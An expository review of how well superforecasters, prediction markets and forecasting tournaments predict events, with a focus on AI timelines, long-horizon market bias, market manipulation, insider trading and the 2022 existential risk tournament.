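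In the third season, the project randomly assigned about 1,340 people to one of the two designs. Over 147 questions, the double auction scored 0.245 and the market maker 0.211 on the same 0-to-2 scale. The double auction did worst on questions with fewer than 100 traders and early in a question's life. Traders chose which questions to bet on, so something else about the unpopular questions may explain part of that pattern. But the pattern fits Hanson's prediction and laboratory evidence. *Prediction markets* (Healy et al., 2010) found that a repeated poll did better than a double auction when information was complex and traders were few.

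So the polls beat the markets in 2017 partly because the markets used a design that works badly with few traders. Many AI contracts are likely to attract few, and their operators could partly avoid this problem by supplying a market maker.

### People or mechanism

By the fourth season, the project had enough superforecasters to fill both a market and a poll, and it used the better market design. Atanasov and colleagues compared the two superforecaster groups with ordinary forecasters, who outnumbered the superforecasters by more than three to one in each system. All four groups forecast the same 136 questions. Scores use the 0-to-2 scale, with an adjustment for questions whose answers have a natural order.

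| | Ordinary forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Market with a market maker | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) |
| Team poll with weighting formula | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) |

Using superforecasters improved the score by about 0.045 and using a poll improved it by about 0.015, but only the first improvement was too large to attribute to chance. The choice of forecasters also mattered more than the formula. A plain average of the superforecasters' answers scored 0.166, much better than the full formula applied to three times as many ordinary forecasters.

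Very small groups still forecast well. When Atanasov and colleagues kept only two of the ten superforecaster teams, or 24 to 28 people, the plain average's score worsened to 0.176 at most. The remaining gap between market and poll also looks easy to close. Extremizing the superforecasters' market prices by the amount that had worked best in the previous season improved their score from 0.173 to 0.161.

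The comparison between superforecasters and ordinary forecasters reflects training and effort as well as talent. The superforecasters had attended workshops, and on average they answered more than 70% of the questions and made over five forecasts on each. Most returning superforecasters also chose which system to join, and 85 of 107 stayed in the polls, which may have given the polls a small advantage. These problems matter less to someone setting up a panel than to a psychologist, because the organizer can recruit engaged people with good records without knowing exactly why they are good.

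### Did superforecasters beat intelligence analysts by 30%?

The best-known claim about superforecasters is that they were 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read classified information. If this is true, forecasting skill can outweigh a large advantage in information.

The claim first appeared in November 2013, when the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported leaked results. People now cite a later draft paper by Seth Goldstein and colleagues, which compared the Good Judgment Project with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, an internal market where analysts traded. On 139 questions, the project's best method had a Brier score of 0.15, about 35% lower than the analysts' market score of 0.23.

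Leech and Yagudin argue that much of this gap came from the method of combining forecasts. They note that in the same paper, the project's volunteers did about as well in a market of their own as the analysts did in theirs. A plain average of the volunteers' poll forecasts was notably worse than the analysts' market. The winning method weighted the project's poll forecasts by forecasters' records, expertise and test scores, then extremized the result. Goldstein and colleagues also chose it as the best of about twenty methods after seeing the scores, although several others came within 2% of it.

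Yagudin infers that polling the analysts and applying the same formula would have closed much of the gap. That is plausible, given how much the formula achieved in Dana and colleagues' data, but nobody polled the analysts, so the size of the effect is unknown. Commenters on the review suggested other explanations for the gap. Volunteers received gift certificates, analysts may give secret information too much weight, and the analysts' market had restricted membership, which probably meant thin trading.

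The comparison did not test superforecasters separately. One commenter, Tim Oliver, pointed out that the winning method drew on thousands of ordinary forecasters and only a few dozen superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, later confirmed that the paper had no separate pool of superforecasters, and Leech and Yagudin corrected their review. Atanasov and colleagues still repeat the claim about superforecasters in their 2024 paper, citing Goldstein.

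It is also unclear whether the analysts' market represents what intelligence agencies tell governments, mostly in written reports. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, asked five other analysts to read such reports and estimate the probabilities they implied, and concluded that the market was more accurate. Mandel (2019) disputed this in a commentary, *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate*. The five readers' average scores ranged from 0.145 to 0.362, so a report's apparent accuracy depended heavily on who read it. The agencies could settle this by attaching probabilities to their judgments and scoring them, but they don't do so systematically, as Friedman and Zeckhauser complain in *Why Assessing Estimative Accuracy is Feasible and Desirable*.

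A fair test would compare a crowd of specialists with a crowd of skilled forecasters, using the same method to combine each crowd's forecasts. Leech and Yagudin found only one such study, an unpublished extension of work on disease forecasting, in which the skilled forecasters outperformed the specialists by about 3%.

### Superforecasters against real money

The Good Judgment Project's markets used play money. Markets with large sums at stake might be better, and Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, has called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now".

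In *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, Karvetski compared superforecasters with Polymarket on 25 interest-rate decisions by the central banks of the United States, the euro area, Britain and Japan. The superforecasters' average score per meeting was 0.102, against 0.126 for Polymarket (lower is better). They also had the better score on 76% of 1,756 daily forecasts, but this is weaker evidence than the number of forecasts suggests, because all the forecasts for a meeting are scored against the same outcome and there were only 25 outcomes. Karvetski works for Good Judgment.

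The columnist Aaron Brown reanalysed the comparison for Bloomberg in February 2026, in an article that Advisor Perspectives republished. Brown calculated that the best blend, 60% superforecasters and 40% Polymarket, was more accurate than either source alone. That proves little by itself, because a blend chosen to fit past results can always match the better source on those results by giving it all the weight. Brown mentions no test on later meetings. The market's 40% weight is more informative, because it suggests that Polymarket's traders knew things the superforecasters had missed. Dana and colleagues' midpoint is better evidence for blending, since nobody tuned its weights to the results.

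Some evidence also comes from outside the company. *The copier line*, a 2026 analysis of a benchmark built for AI forecasters, found that the superforecasters' median beat the market price that forecasters had been shown. The p-value was 0.017, not corrected for the hundreds of other entries tested.

Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared superforecasters' and Polymarket's forecasts for 16 American races on the day before the November 2026 vote. The superforecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101. These scores must be on the ordinary scale from 0 to 1, since on the other scale the errors in Iowa and South Carolina alone would exceed the superforecasters' total. Good Judgment calculated the scores on the assumption that the Democrat Mary Peltola would win Alaska. The Associated Press called that race for her on 17 November, as Hanson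 (2026) reported in *Mary Peltola wins Alaska Senate election in final Democratic flip*, so the scores need no correction.

Good Judgment chose what to publish about its own product, but the small number of races is a bigger problem. The superforecasters gave the Democrat in Iowa a 52% chance, and Polymarket gave 43%. The Democrat won, and that race accounted for about two-fifths of the superforecasters' lead. If the Republican had won Iowa, the lead would have shrunk from 0.015 to about 0.004. If the Republican had also won South Carolina, which both forecasts rated likely, the lead would have almost disappeared.

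The races weren't independent either. In Iowa, Kansas, Ohio, Michigan and South Carolina, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a higher probability of winning than Polymarket did. All five Democrats won in a year when their party reached 56 seats, so a single correct judgment about the national mood could explain most of the result.

McClure (2026), in *Polymarket vs FLIPR House predictions*, compared Polymarket with the statistician Nate Silver's model on 415 House seats, but even that many races did not settle which was more accurate. Polymarket scored 0.0249 and the model 0.0285, a difference of about 1.5 standard errors. Most of the seats were safe, and on 289 of them the two scores were practically identical.

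Timing also affected how markets compared with other forecasts. A *New York Times* analysis, quoted by Political Wire in *How Accurate Were the Prediction Markets?* (2026), found that for most of the campaign markets did no better than forecasts based on polling and other indicators. Markets did better only as election day approached and the polls became outdated. *FiftyPlusOne first among forecasters in calling 2026 U.S. House election* (Morris, 2026) reports that Morris's own statistical model gave better odds than the exchange Kalshi on control of each chamber on every one of the last 95 days. As with the central banks, those 95 days cover only one outcome for the House and one for the Senate. But the result is consistent with the *Times* finding that a model can match or beat a market months ahead. Good Judgment made its comparison with Polymarket on the eve of the vote, when markets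 usually do best.

### The conditions behind these results

Half of the questions in the IARPA tournament were open for 82 days or less. Forecasters could research them in public sources and often had a usable base rate, such as how frequently a central bank changes its rates or a sitting president loses office. They also got regular feedback. Atanasov estimates that about twenty resolved questions are enough to start identifying the better forecasters, and an active volunteer could reach that number within a season.

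Forecasts of next year's benchmark scores or AI companies' revenue offer much the same conditions. An organiser could run a panel for a year, give more weight to the people who did well, and expect an improvement. To forecast the date of AGI, the organiser would have to base the weights on short-run questions and hope that skill carries over. There is some reason to doubt that it would, because the accuracy of Tetlock's experts had mostly disappeared for forecasts five years ahead. Atanasov and colleagues list long-term trends and rare events among the subjects on which small elite crowds still need testing.

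The tournaments also asked about world politics, where specialists had little advantage over well-informed outsiders. Specialists may have a larger advantage in machine learning. Leech and Yagudin put a 40% probability on technical knowledge significantly improving forecasts in that field, and on organisers needing to look for competent machine-learning professionals who enjoy forecasting. They would still select those people by their scores.

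## Public markets and crowd platforms on AI questions

Public forecasting websites let almost anyone take part, whereas Tetlock's project recruited its forecasters, trained many of them and ranked them for years. The best-known sites are Polymarket and Kalshi, where people trade for real money; Manifold, a market that runs mostly on play money; and Metaculus, a prediction poll that rewards accuracy with points and rankings. For many AI questions, a planner can find a current probability only on these sites.

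### A million resolved questions

In October 2026 *PNAS* published a test of all four platforms by Michael Gilead's team at Tel Aviv University. The team compared 1,014,122 forecasts with what happened. The forecasts covered ten years and twelve domains, including elections, geopolitics, technology and security, and were made from a few hours to several years ahead. The main result, which Tabarrok (2026) quotes in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate*, was that events the platforms gave a p% chance happened about p% of the time.

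Good calibration doesn't show that a forecaster is well informed, because one who knows only the base rate can also be perfectly calibrated, like the one who gave every cardinal a 1% chance of becoming pope. The platforms seem to start out closer to that forecaster and become better informed later. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), they were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a contract's life. Accuracy then improved mainly because participants got better at telling the events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The preprint of the study, *The knowability of the future*, concluded from the early calibration that the future may be "statistically knowable earlier and more broadly than often assumed", although a crowd that knew only base rates would be calibrated too. The published abstract omits this conclusion and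 says that the platforms don't provide certainty about individual events.

Despite their good average, the platforms overestimated the chances of events involving military conflict, international relations and technology, and underestimated those involving elections. Technology is the closest of these domains to AI, so a reasonable first guess is that prices on AI contracts are a little too high. I would be wary of adjusting every AI contract downward, though.

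Many technology contracts are about whether a company will ship a product by a certain date, and products often ship late. Forecasts of test scores, which also count as technology, could err in the other direction by being too low.

Corrections from different studies can also conflict. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026), which uses Kalshi and Polymarket data, finds that prices of political contracts tend to sit too close to 50%. On that evidence, a political contract at 10 cents is probably too expensive. But if the contract is about an election, the *PNAS* result suggests it is too cheap.

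Scoring only resolved questions can also make accurate long-run AI forecasts look wrong. Suppose that in 2022 a platform opened 100 contracts, each on whether a different AI milestone would happen by 2040, and traders correctly priced each at 50 cents. By 2026, perhaps 15 of the milestones have happened and their contracts have paid out. None has resolved as "no", because the deadline is still 14 years away. Anyone who scored only the resolved contracts would find that events priced at 50% happened every time, and would wrongly conclude that traders had priced the milestones far too low.

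### What people can bet on

Most AI contracts on the two real-money exchanges are short-term and recur often. Traders can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of the month, or on whether a company will release a named model by a certain date. A public leaderboard based on users' votes usually settles the best-model bets.

The exchanges are now very large, mostly because of sport. ECAEF's *Prediction markets as risk barometers?* reports that Polymarket's volume reached $26.2 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and that sport makes up more than 80% of prediction-market trading worldwide. *Mantic Monday*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post, gave sport's share as 81% on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket.

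Outside sport, a few popular contracts attract most of the money. Asterisk's *are prediction markets good for anything* counted 2,821 markets on risks such as bank failures, disease outbreaks and military strikes. Their combined volume was $3.8 billion, an average of about $1.3 million, but the median market had only $82,000.

*Why prediction markets aren't popular* (Works in Progress, 2024) argues that these markets attract few savers or gamblers. Savers buy shares because shares tend to rise over time, but in a prediction market one trader's gain is another's loss. Gamblers accept that but want quick results. Without either group to trade against, professionals have little reason to do careful research. Sports contracts have since attracted gamblers, who may also trade monthly contracts on the best AI model but probably won't trade one on employment in 2031. *We need well-capitalized prediction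 markets for AI impacts* proposes contracts on wages, employment and labour-force participation one, two and five years ahead, which official American statistics could settle. It argues that planners need these markets and that none yet exist.

A heavily traded market can still lack informed traders. After an outbreak of hantavirus on a cruise ship in May 2026, Polymarket traders put the chance of the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic that year at 19%. The price later fell to 5%, with about $14 million traded. Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* reports that researchers doubt how well such markets forecast outbreaks, because the traders often lack specialist knowledge. Markets on AI questions could have the same weakness when the questions require technical knowledge.

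Metaculus has collected 3.89 million predictions on more than 24,000 questions, but questions on its front page in mid-2026 had anywhere from 5 to 115 forecasters. A small group can forecast well, as the Good Judgment Project's superforecaster teams showed, but the project had selected those people for their track records, while Metaculus users choose which questions to forecast.

The platforms have a limited record of scored forecasts on AI. In 2023, Metaculus staff examined the site's resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts beat chance. That is a weak standard, and the result is little evidence of accuracy on questions that resolve decades later.

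### The moving date of AGI

According to Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, one of the site's most cited questions is about when AGI will arrive. Benjamin Todd of the careers charity 80,000 Hours reported in *Shrinking AGI timelines* (2025) that the median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away in 2020. By December 2024 the median was 2031, with a 25% chance of AGI by 2027. Around the beginning of 2026, it had moved back to about 2033.

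So the expected date moved almost 40 years closer in about four years. Forecasters who use their information well will already have made any revision they could see coming, so the direction of their next one should be unpredictable. A long series of revisions in the same direction therefore suggests that these forecasters reacted too slowly to progress in AI, although several real surprises in a row would produce the same pattern.

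The date also depends on an unusual definition, which requires a single AI system to pass a two-hour Turing test against expert judges, do well on a broad set of exam questions, solve interview-level programming problems and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. Language models already do very well on exams and programming, so the robotics requirement could delay the date by years. A government worried about AI taking office jobs might need to act long before AI meets that requirement.

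Exact criteria are still better than vague ones. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found many that nobody could judge. One from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would arrive between 1972 and 1988, with no standard for how accurate they had to be. Another was about machines outperforming people on "high-IQ" tasks, and it was unclear whether a chess computer counted.

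Even a short-run question with a simple answer can end in a dispute over how to resolve it. In December 2025 *Time* magazine named the "Architects of AI" its Person of the Year. Lockwood (2026), in *The limits of prediction markets*, notes that people had bet $55 million on the choice at Polymarket and $19 million at Kalshi. They could bet on Elon Musk, on Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang or on "AI", but not on that exact phrase, and a furious argument followed about who had won. The price of such a contract therefore reflects both how likely traders think the event is and how they expect the platform to rule on it. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, complains that users of these sites constantly have to deal with people gaming the resolution criteria.

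In *A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science*, Klett (2026) proposes contracts that never need a final ruling. People would trade indefinitely on a broad claim, such as that language models generalise beyond their training data. Researchers would also open markets on individual experiments, and would have to bet their profits from these for or against the broad claim, depending on what they found. Each experiment would then move the broad claim's price. But with no final payment, traders would profit by guessing where others will push that price next, and it could differ from the truth for a long time.

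### Why distant contracts give poor probabilities

A contract that pays in ten years ties up money that could earn interest elsewhere. Suppose a trader could earn 4% a year in a safe account and thinks an event has a 90% chance of happening within ten years.

1. A contract that pays $1 if the event happens will be worth 90 cents on average when it pays out.
2. In the safe account, $1 grows to 1.04¹⁰, or about $1.48, over the ten years.
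3. The contract is therefore worth 0.90 / 1.48, or about 61 cents today. The trader won't pay more.
4. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, is worth 10 cents on average at the end and about 7 cents today. The trader will buy it only if the first contract costs more than 93 cents.

At any price between 61 and 93 cents, this trader does better by staying out. The width of that gap doesn't depend on what the trader believes. For an interest rate r and a wait of T years, it is

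1 − 1/(1 + r)^T

At 4%, the gap is about a third of a cent for a one-month contract, 7.5 cents for two years and 32 cents for ten. This matters most for unlikely events. Someone who thinks a disaster has a 3% chance of happening within ten years would not bet against it until the price passed 34 cents. If enthusiasts push the price to 20 cents, that person has no financial reason to correct it, despite thinking it nearly seven times too high.

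The cost of waiting also pulls prices towards 50%. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, explains this argument by the economist Werner Antweiler. At a price of 20 cents, betting on the event costs 20 cents and betting against it costs 80. A trader who spots a two-cent error can therefore expect a 10% return if the error favours betting on the event, but only 2.5% if it favours betting against it. More people will find the 10% return worth the wait, and their buying raises the price. Above 50 cents, betting against the event costs less, so the same effect lowers the price.

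Maresca cites Page and Clemen (2013), who studied more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on the Intrade exchange. Prices were reasonably accurate near the end of a contract, but prices for distant events showed the expected bias, of 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points. Waiting costs may not explain all of this bias, because traders also know less about distant events.

### Paying traders to wait

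Platforms can remedy this by paying interest on the money in open positions, which Kalshi began doing in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025. If the platform pays the same 4% as the safe account, the gap in the example disappears, and the trader will pay up to 90 cents.

No contract lasting several years had finished under the new rules when Maresca wrote, so Maresca simulated the effect with language models as traders. The simulated markets lasted either four days or two years, with and without interest, and the models received the same information in all of them. The models put 17% of their wealth into the two-year markets without interest and 62% with interest, compared with 75% in the four-day markets. Interest also removed about 83% of the accuracy lost to the longer wait, though that loss was small. Without interest, the longer wait biased prices by 0.72 percentage points,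 compared with about 6 in an extension of Antweiler's model.

The result on participation is more convincing than the finding that the bias is small, because language models may trade more rationally than people do and two years is short compared with many AGI forecasts. The interest can also shrink, because the exchanges pay it on the current value of a position. Someone who buys 1,000 contracts at 50 cents and sees the price fall to 25 cents earns interest on $250 instead of $500. Traders who expect 7% a year from shares would still lose out by accepting 4%. Over ten years, they would face a gap of about 25 cents on a contract that pays $1. They also risk the exchange closing, as Intrade did in 2013.

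Metaculus avoids this problem because its users don't stake money, and play money may be good enough for questions that resolve soon. Servan-Schreiber, who has made a living from prediction markets for 25 years, says in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* (2026) that an experiment more than 20 years ago disproved the claim that markets need real money. But points awarded in 2050 give forecasters little reason to do careful research today.

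### How cheaply a trader can move a price

In a market with little money, one person can change the published probability. Manifold uses an automatic market maker that holds a pool of "yes" and "no" shares and keeps the product of the two numbers constant. If it holds y "yes" shares and n "no" shares, the price of "yes" is n / (n + y).

Suppose the pool holds 100 "yes" shares and 100 "no" shares, so the price is 50%. A trader who spends about 10.6 units on "yes" receives 20.1 shares and moves the price to 55%. If the true chance is 50%, those shares are worth about 10.05 units on average, so the trader has moved the public forecast by five points at an expected cost of about half a unit. With ten times as many shares in the pool, the same move would cost ten times as much.

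Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, tested how long the effects of price manipulation last. In each of 817 Manifold markets, they chose at random to raise the price by five points, lower it by five points or leave it alone. Other traders reversed part of the change, mostly in the first week, but the effect was still visible after 60 days. Prices recovered better in markets with more traders and in those where people could check the price against another platform. A follow-up with a currency that users could exchange for dollars gave similar results.

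The effect lasted partly because traders can reasonably treat a price change as a sign that someone has information they lack. By contrast, an earlier racetrack experiment by the economist Colin Camerer found that the effect of large bets, which he later cancelled, vanished within about 20 minutes. Long-run AI contracts are more like Rasooly and Rozzi's markets. They often have few traders, and years pass before any event could prove a price wrong. An AI company that wanted to look like the favourite to reach AGI could probably buy that impression cheaply.

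Traders can also try to change the result. Servan-Schreiber mentions recent prediction market scandals that involved manipulated temperature readings and threats to journalists. A trader with a large position on the month's best AI model would have a similar motive to influence votes on the leaderboard.

### Insiders

Employees often know release dates that outsiders can only guess. Outsiders might think a model has a 30% chance of coming out this week. If an employee who knows it will come out buys shares until the price reaches 90 cents, the public forecast becomes much more accurate.

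Someone at OpenAI has probably traded on inside information. *Wired* reported in February 2026 that the company had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. It also reported that the data company Unusual Whales had found 13 new accounts that bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that employees owned the accounts.

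In April 2026, one Fortune headline quoted an economist behind the theory of prediction markets as saying that insider trading is "the whole point", and another reported that a new federal enforcer wanted to end it. Supporters are right that insiders improve prices, but a planner gains little from learning about a browser 40 hours early, and the harms could be larger. Employees break their duty of confidentiality, and outsiders who keep losing to them may stop trading, which makes the market less liquid. Insiders might even delay a release to win a bet. Their trades can also expose information that should stay secret, as *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (Landymore, 2026) describes for military operations.

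Insiders help most when somebody already knows the answer. An employee who has seen an unreleased model's test results could improve a forecast of next year's scores. Employees don't have similar knowledge of when AGI will arrive, because the research that will determine the date hasn't happened yet.

### Betting on extinction with a loan

A market price can't show how likely traders think extinction is, because anyone who bet on extinction could never collect. Two people who disagree can still bet if the optimist pays first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave $100 to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by 2030. The bet is in effect a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which makes sense for Yudkowsky only if the chance of having to repay it is low enough.

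Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same reasoning to the whole bond market in *AGI and the EMH* (2023). The EMH, or efficient-market hypothesis, is the idea that prices reflect the available information. People who expect extinction have less reason to save. So do people who expect AI to make everyone enormously rich, because an extra dollar will matter much less to them later. Both groups would lend less and borrow more, which should raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. Long-term real rates were low, so they concluded that investors did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

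Assume that an extra dollar will be worth nothing to a lender if humanity is extinct, and almost nothing if growth has been explosive. If the probability of either happening before a bond pays out is p, lenders need the repayment to be 1/(1 − p) times as large. Spread over the life of the bond, this increase should raise the annual interest rate by the following amounts.

| Chance of explosive growth or extinction | Ten-year bond | 30-year bond |
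|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.3 points | 0.1 points |
| 20% | 2.3 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |

Low rates are therefore evidence that the average investor does not see a 50% chance of AI transforming or ending the world within ten years. They are almost no evidence for or against a 3% chance, because inflation fears, government borrowing and central banks all move rates by more than the 0.3 points such a chance would add. If rates did rise, we also could not tell from the rise whether investors expected riches or extinction.

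*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US bond yields around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what should happen if a release made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner. In the paper's model, the fall means that investors either lowered their growth forecasts or thought extreme outcomes less likely. However, there were only a few releases, and other economic news also moved yields during those weeks. Yields could also fall after an impressive release if investors had expected an even better one.

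The theory behind the interest-rate argument is also disputable. People who expect AI to take their jobs might save more so that they own shares before their wages fall, which would push rates down. The argument also depends on informed traders being able to correct a wrong rate. A trader who is sure that explosive growth will come in 2035 can bet on rising rates, but may lose money for years before other investors agree. If extinction comes instead, the trader will have no time to spend the profit. Bond markets are much larger than any prediction market, but traders who use them to bet on distant AI outcomes still have to wait for their profits.

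## The 2022 tournament on existential risk

Markets can't reward anyone for correctly predicting extinction, so in 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, working with Tetlock, tried to pay forecasters for something it could check sooner. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October and asked 169 superforecasters and domain experts to forecast threats from AI, pandemics, nuclear war and climate change. A few months earlier, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had argued that ordinary tournaments suit this subject badly because forecasters learn too slowly how accurate they were, and because good short-run proxies for the outcomes that matter are hard to find.

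### Stages, payments and participants

Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, describes the four stages:

1. Participants made their own forecasts.
2. They discussed them online, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts, and could then revise them.
3. The organisers merged each superforecaster group with an expert group. The two sides debated and could revise again.
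4. Each group saw the other groups' forecasts and arguments, and its members could revise one last time.

The tournament had 59 questions, some covering several dates, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. The organisers promised prizes for accurate forecasts about 2024 and 2030, payable after those years. They also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' answers well.

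The experts were not a random sample of their fields. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* noted from the full results that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement see AI as a leading danger. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. One commenter suggested that specialists willing to spend months debating existential risk with strangers are more open to unusual ideas than their colleagues. If so, the experts' median risk estimate is probably higher than a full survey of their fields would show.

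### Scoring people on other people's answers

For questions about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters earn money by predicting other forecasters' answers. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposed dividing people with good forecasting records into two independent teams. Each person predicts the other team's median forecast, and the prize shrinks with the squared distance between the prediction and that median.

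Karger and colleagues use an example to explain why this might reward careful work rather than conformity. Three people estimate how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, and they win a prize only if all three give the same number. They could write 0 with no effort, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. Any of these answers can persist if everyone expects it, because a person who departs from it loses the prize. But suppose one of the three always does the modelling and the other two know this. If they also believe that anyone who does the modelling will reach the same number, their best plan is to do it too.

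That last belief is doubtful for AI risk, because people who work on it give very different estimates. A specialist who thinks the risk is 10%, but expects the other team's median to be 1%, would earn the most by writing 1%. Karger and colleagues reply that forecasters with strong records have little reason to expect bias from one another, and that useful information will spread within a large team. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This argument applies less well to a specialist's trained judgement, which other people can't look up.

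The tournament asked participants for their own forecast and, separately, for a prediction of what the experts and superforecasters would say. Rewards depended on the second answer, so participants had less reason to hide their own views. The published medians are therefore probably close to what people believed, but the payment gave them only an indirect reason to make those beliefs accurate.

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had tested the method by asking 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities, such as Covid cases, temperatures and oil prices, about 25 days ahead. They randomly assigned each person to one of three ways of winning $100: coming closest to what happened, coming closest to the answers of 17 superforecasters, or a lottery. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the lottery group. On a second measure, which used each person's full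 range of estimates, those scored on real outcomes did slightly better than those scored on superforecasters' answers (p = 0.03). These two groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

However, the superforecasters in this experiment were competing to predict real outcomes. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) points out that this set-up is closer to proxy scoring, where people are scored against a good estimate of the truth, than to reciprocal scoring. On extinction by 2100, each group is predicting the opinions of people who will also never be scored on the outcome. The experiment is good evidence that such a prize makes people put in effort, but weak evidence that it leads them to accurate forecasts of distant events.

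### The long-run estimates

These are the groups' median estimates for events by 2100. A catastrophe means the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.074% | 0.55% |
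| An engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of humanity | 4% | 10.25% |

In percentage points, the experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war, but the ratios between their estimates were similar. The experts' estimate of the risk of extinction was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and over seven times for nuclear war. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. Much of the disagreement may therefore be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause, a question that knowledge of machine learning does little to settle.

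The superforecasters' answers about AI also depended heavily on how the organisers asked. According to *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, they gave a 50% chance that "advanced AI" would exist by 2060, but only a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 when the question defined it as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or something equally transformative. They gave a 3.75% chance of transformative AI by 2070, defined as a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%. When the Institute put their forecasts of computing costs, spending and algorithmic progress into a model built by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, the model implied a chance of about 35%. The superforecasters may have had good reasons to reject Cotra's model, but a planner who fed their forecasts into it would get an answer almost ten times higher than the one they gave directly.

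Wording had an even larger effect on the general public. In a separate survey, people's median estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when the question used odds, such as "1 in 1,000", than when it used percentages. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting personally, thought the tournament's participants were less affected by wording because most experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That seems likely, but even an effect a thousand times smaller than the public's would matter for estimates this low.

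Participants who were better at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of every risk. Clancy reports that the best predictors among superforecasters put the risk of extinction at 0.4%, while the worst put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. If people who are better at predicting others' answers are also better at predicting the future, this favours the lower estimates.

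But the pattern could arise without any difference in skill. Suppose the median answer is 1% and everyone assumes that other people agree with them. Someone who believes 0.1% will miss the median by 0.9 points, while someone who believes 30% will miss it by 29 points. If the errors are squared, the second person's is about a thousand times larger. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it, as we would expect if they assumed others agreed with them. Superforecasters may also have found one another easy to predict because they are a small community who have discussed forecasts for years.

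### Why the two sides did not converge

Few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. If they had been weighing evidence impartially, several months of sharing it should have brought their views closer together. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when an embarrassing score was further in the future. As support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run.

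Former participants also blamed the format. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies, by which time the original reasoning had faded from memory, and finding that many people's notes were hasty. Another wanted calls in place of comment threads. A third wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. These complaints suggest that the lack of movement says as much about the discussions as about the arguments. (In a later panel, experts and superforecasters did come closer together.)

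### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved, out of 172 by the Forecasting Research Institute's later count. The resolved questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. The Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

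These questions did little to separate the groups, because many were about unlikely events that did not happen. If experts give such an event 5% and superforecasters give it 1%, and it doesn't happen, the result favours the superforecasters by a ratio of only 99 to 95. The near-tie is therefore compatible with real differences in skill that a harder set of questions would reveal.

The Institute also compared participants with two rules that use no judgement. One is trend extrapolation, and the other is "no change", which predicts that a quantity will stay at its last known value. Individual forecasters beat neither rule. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the difference between a typical participant and one who beats five-sixths of the field. The evidence that this median beat "no change" was weak, and there was no evidence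 that it beat trend extrapolation.

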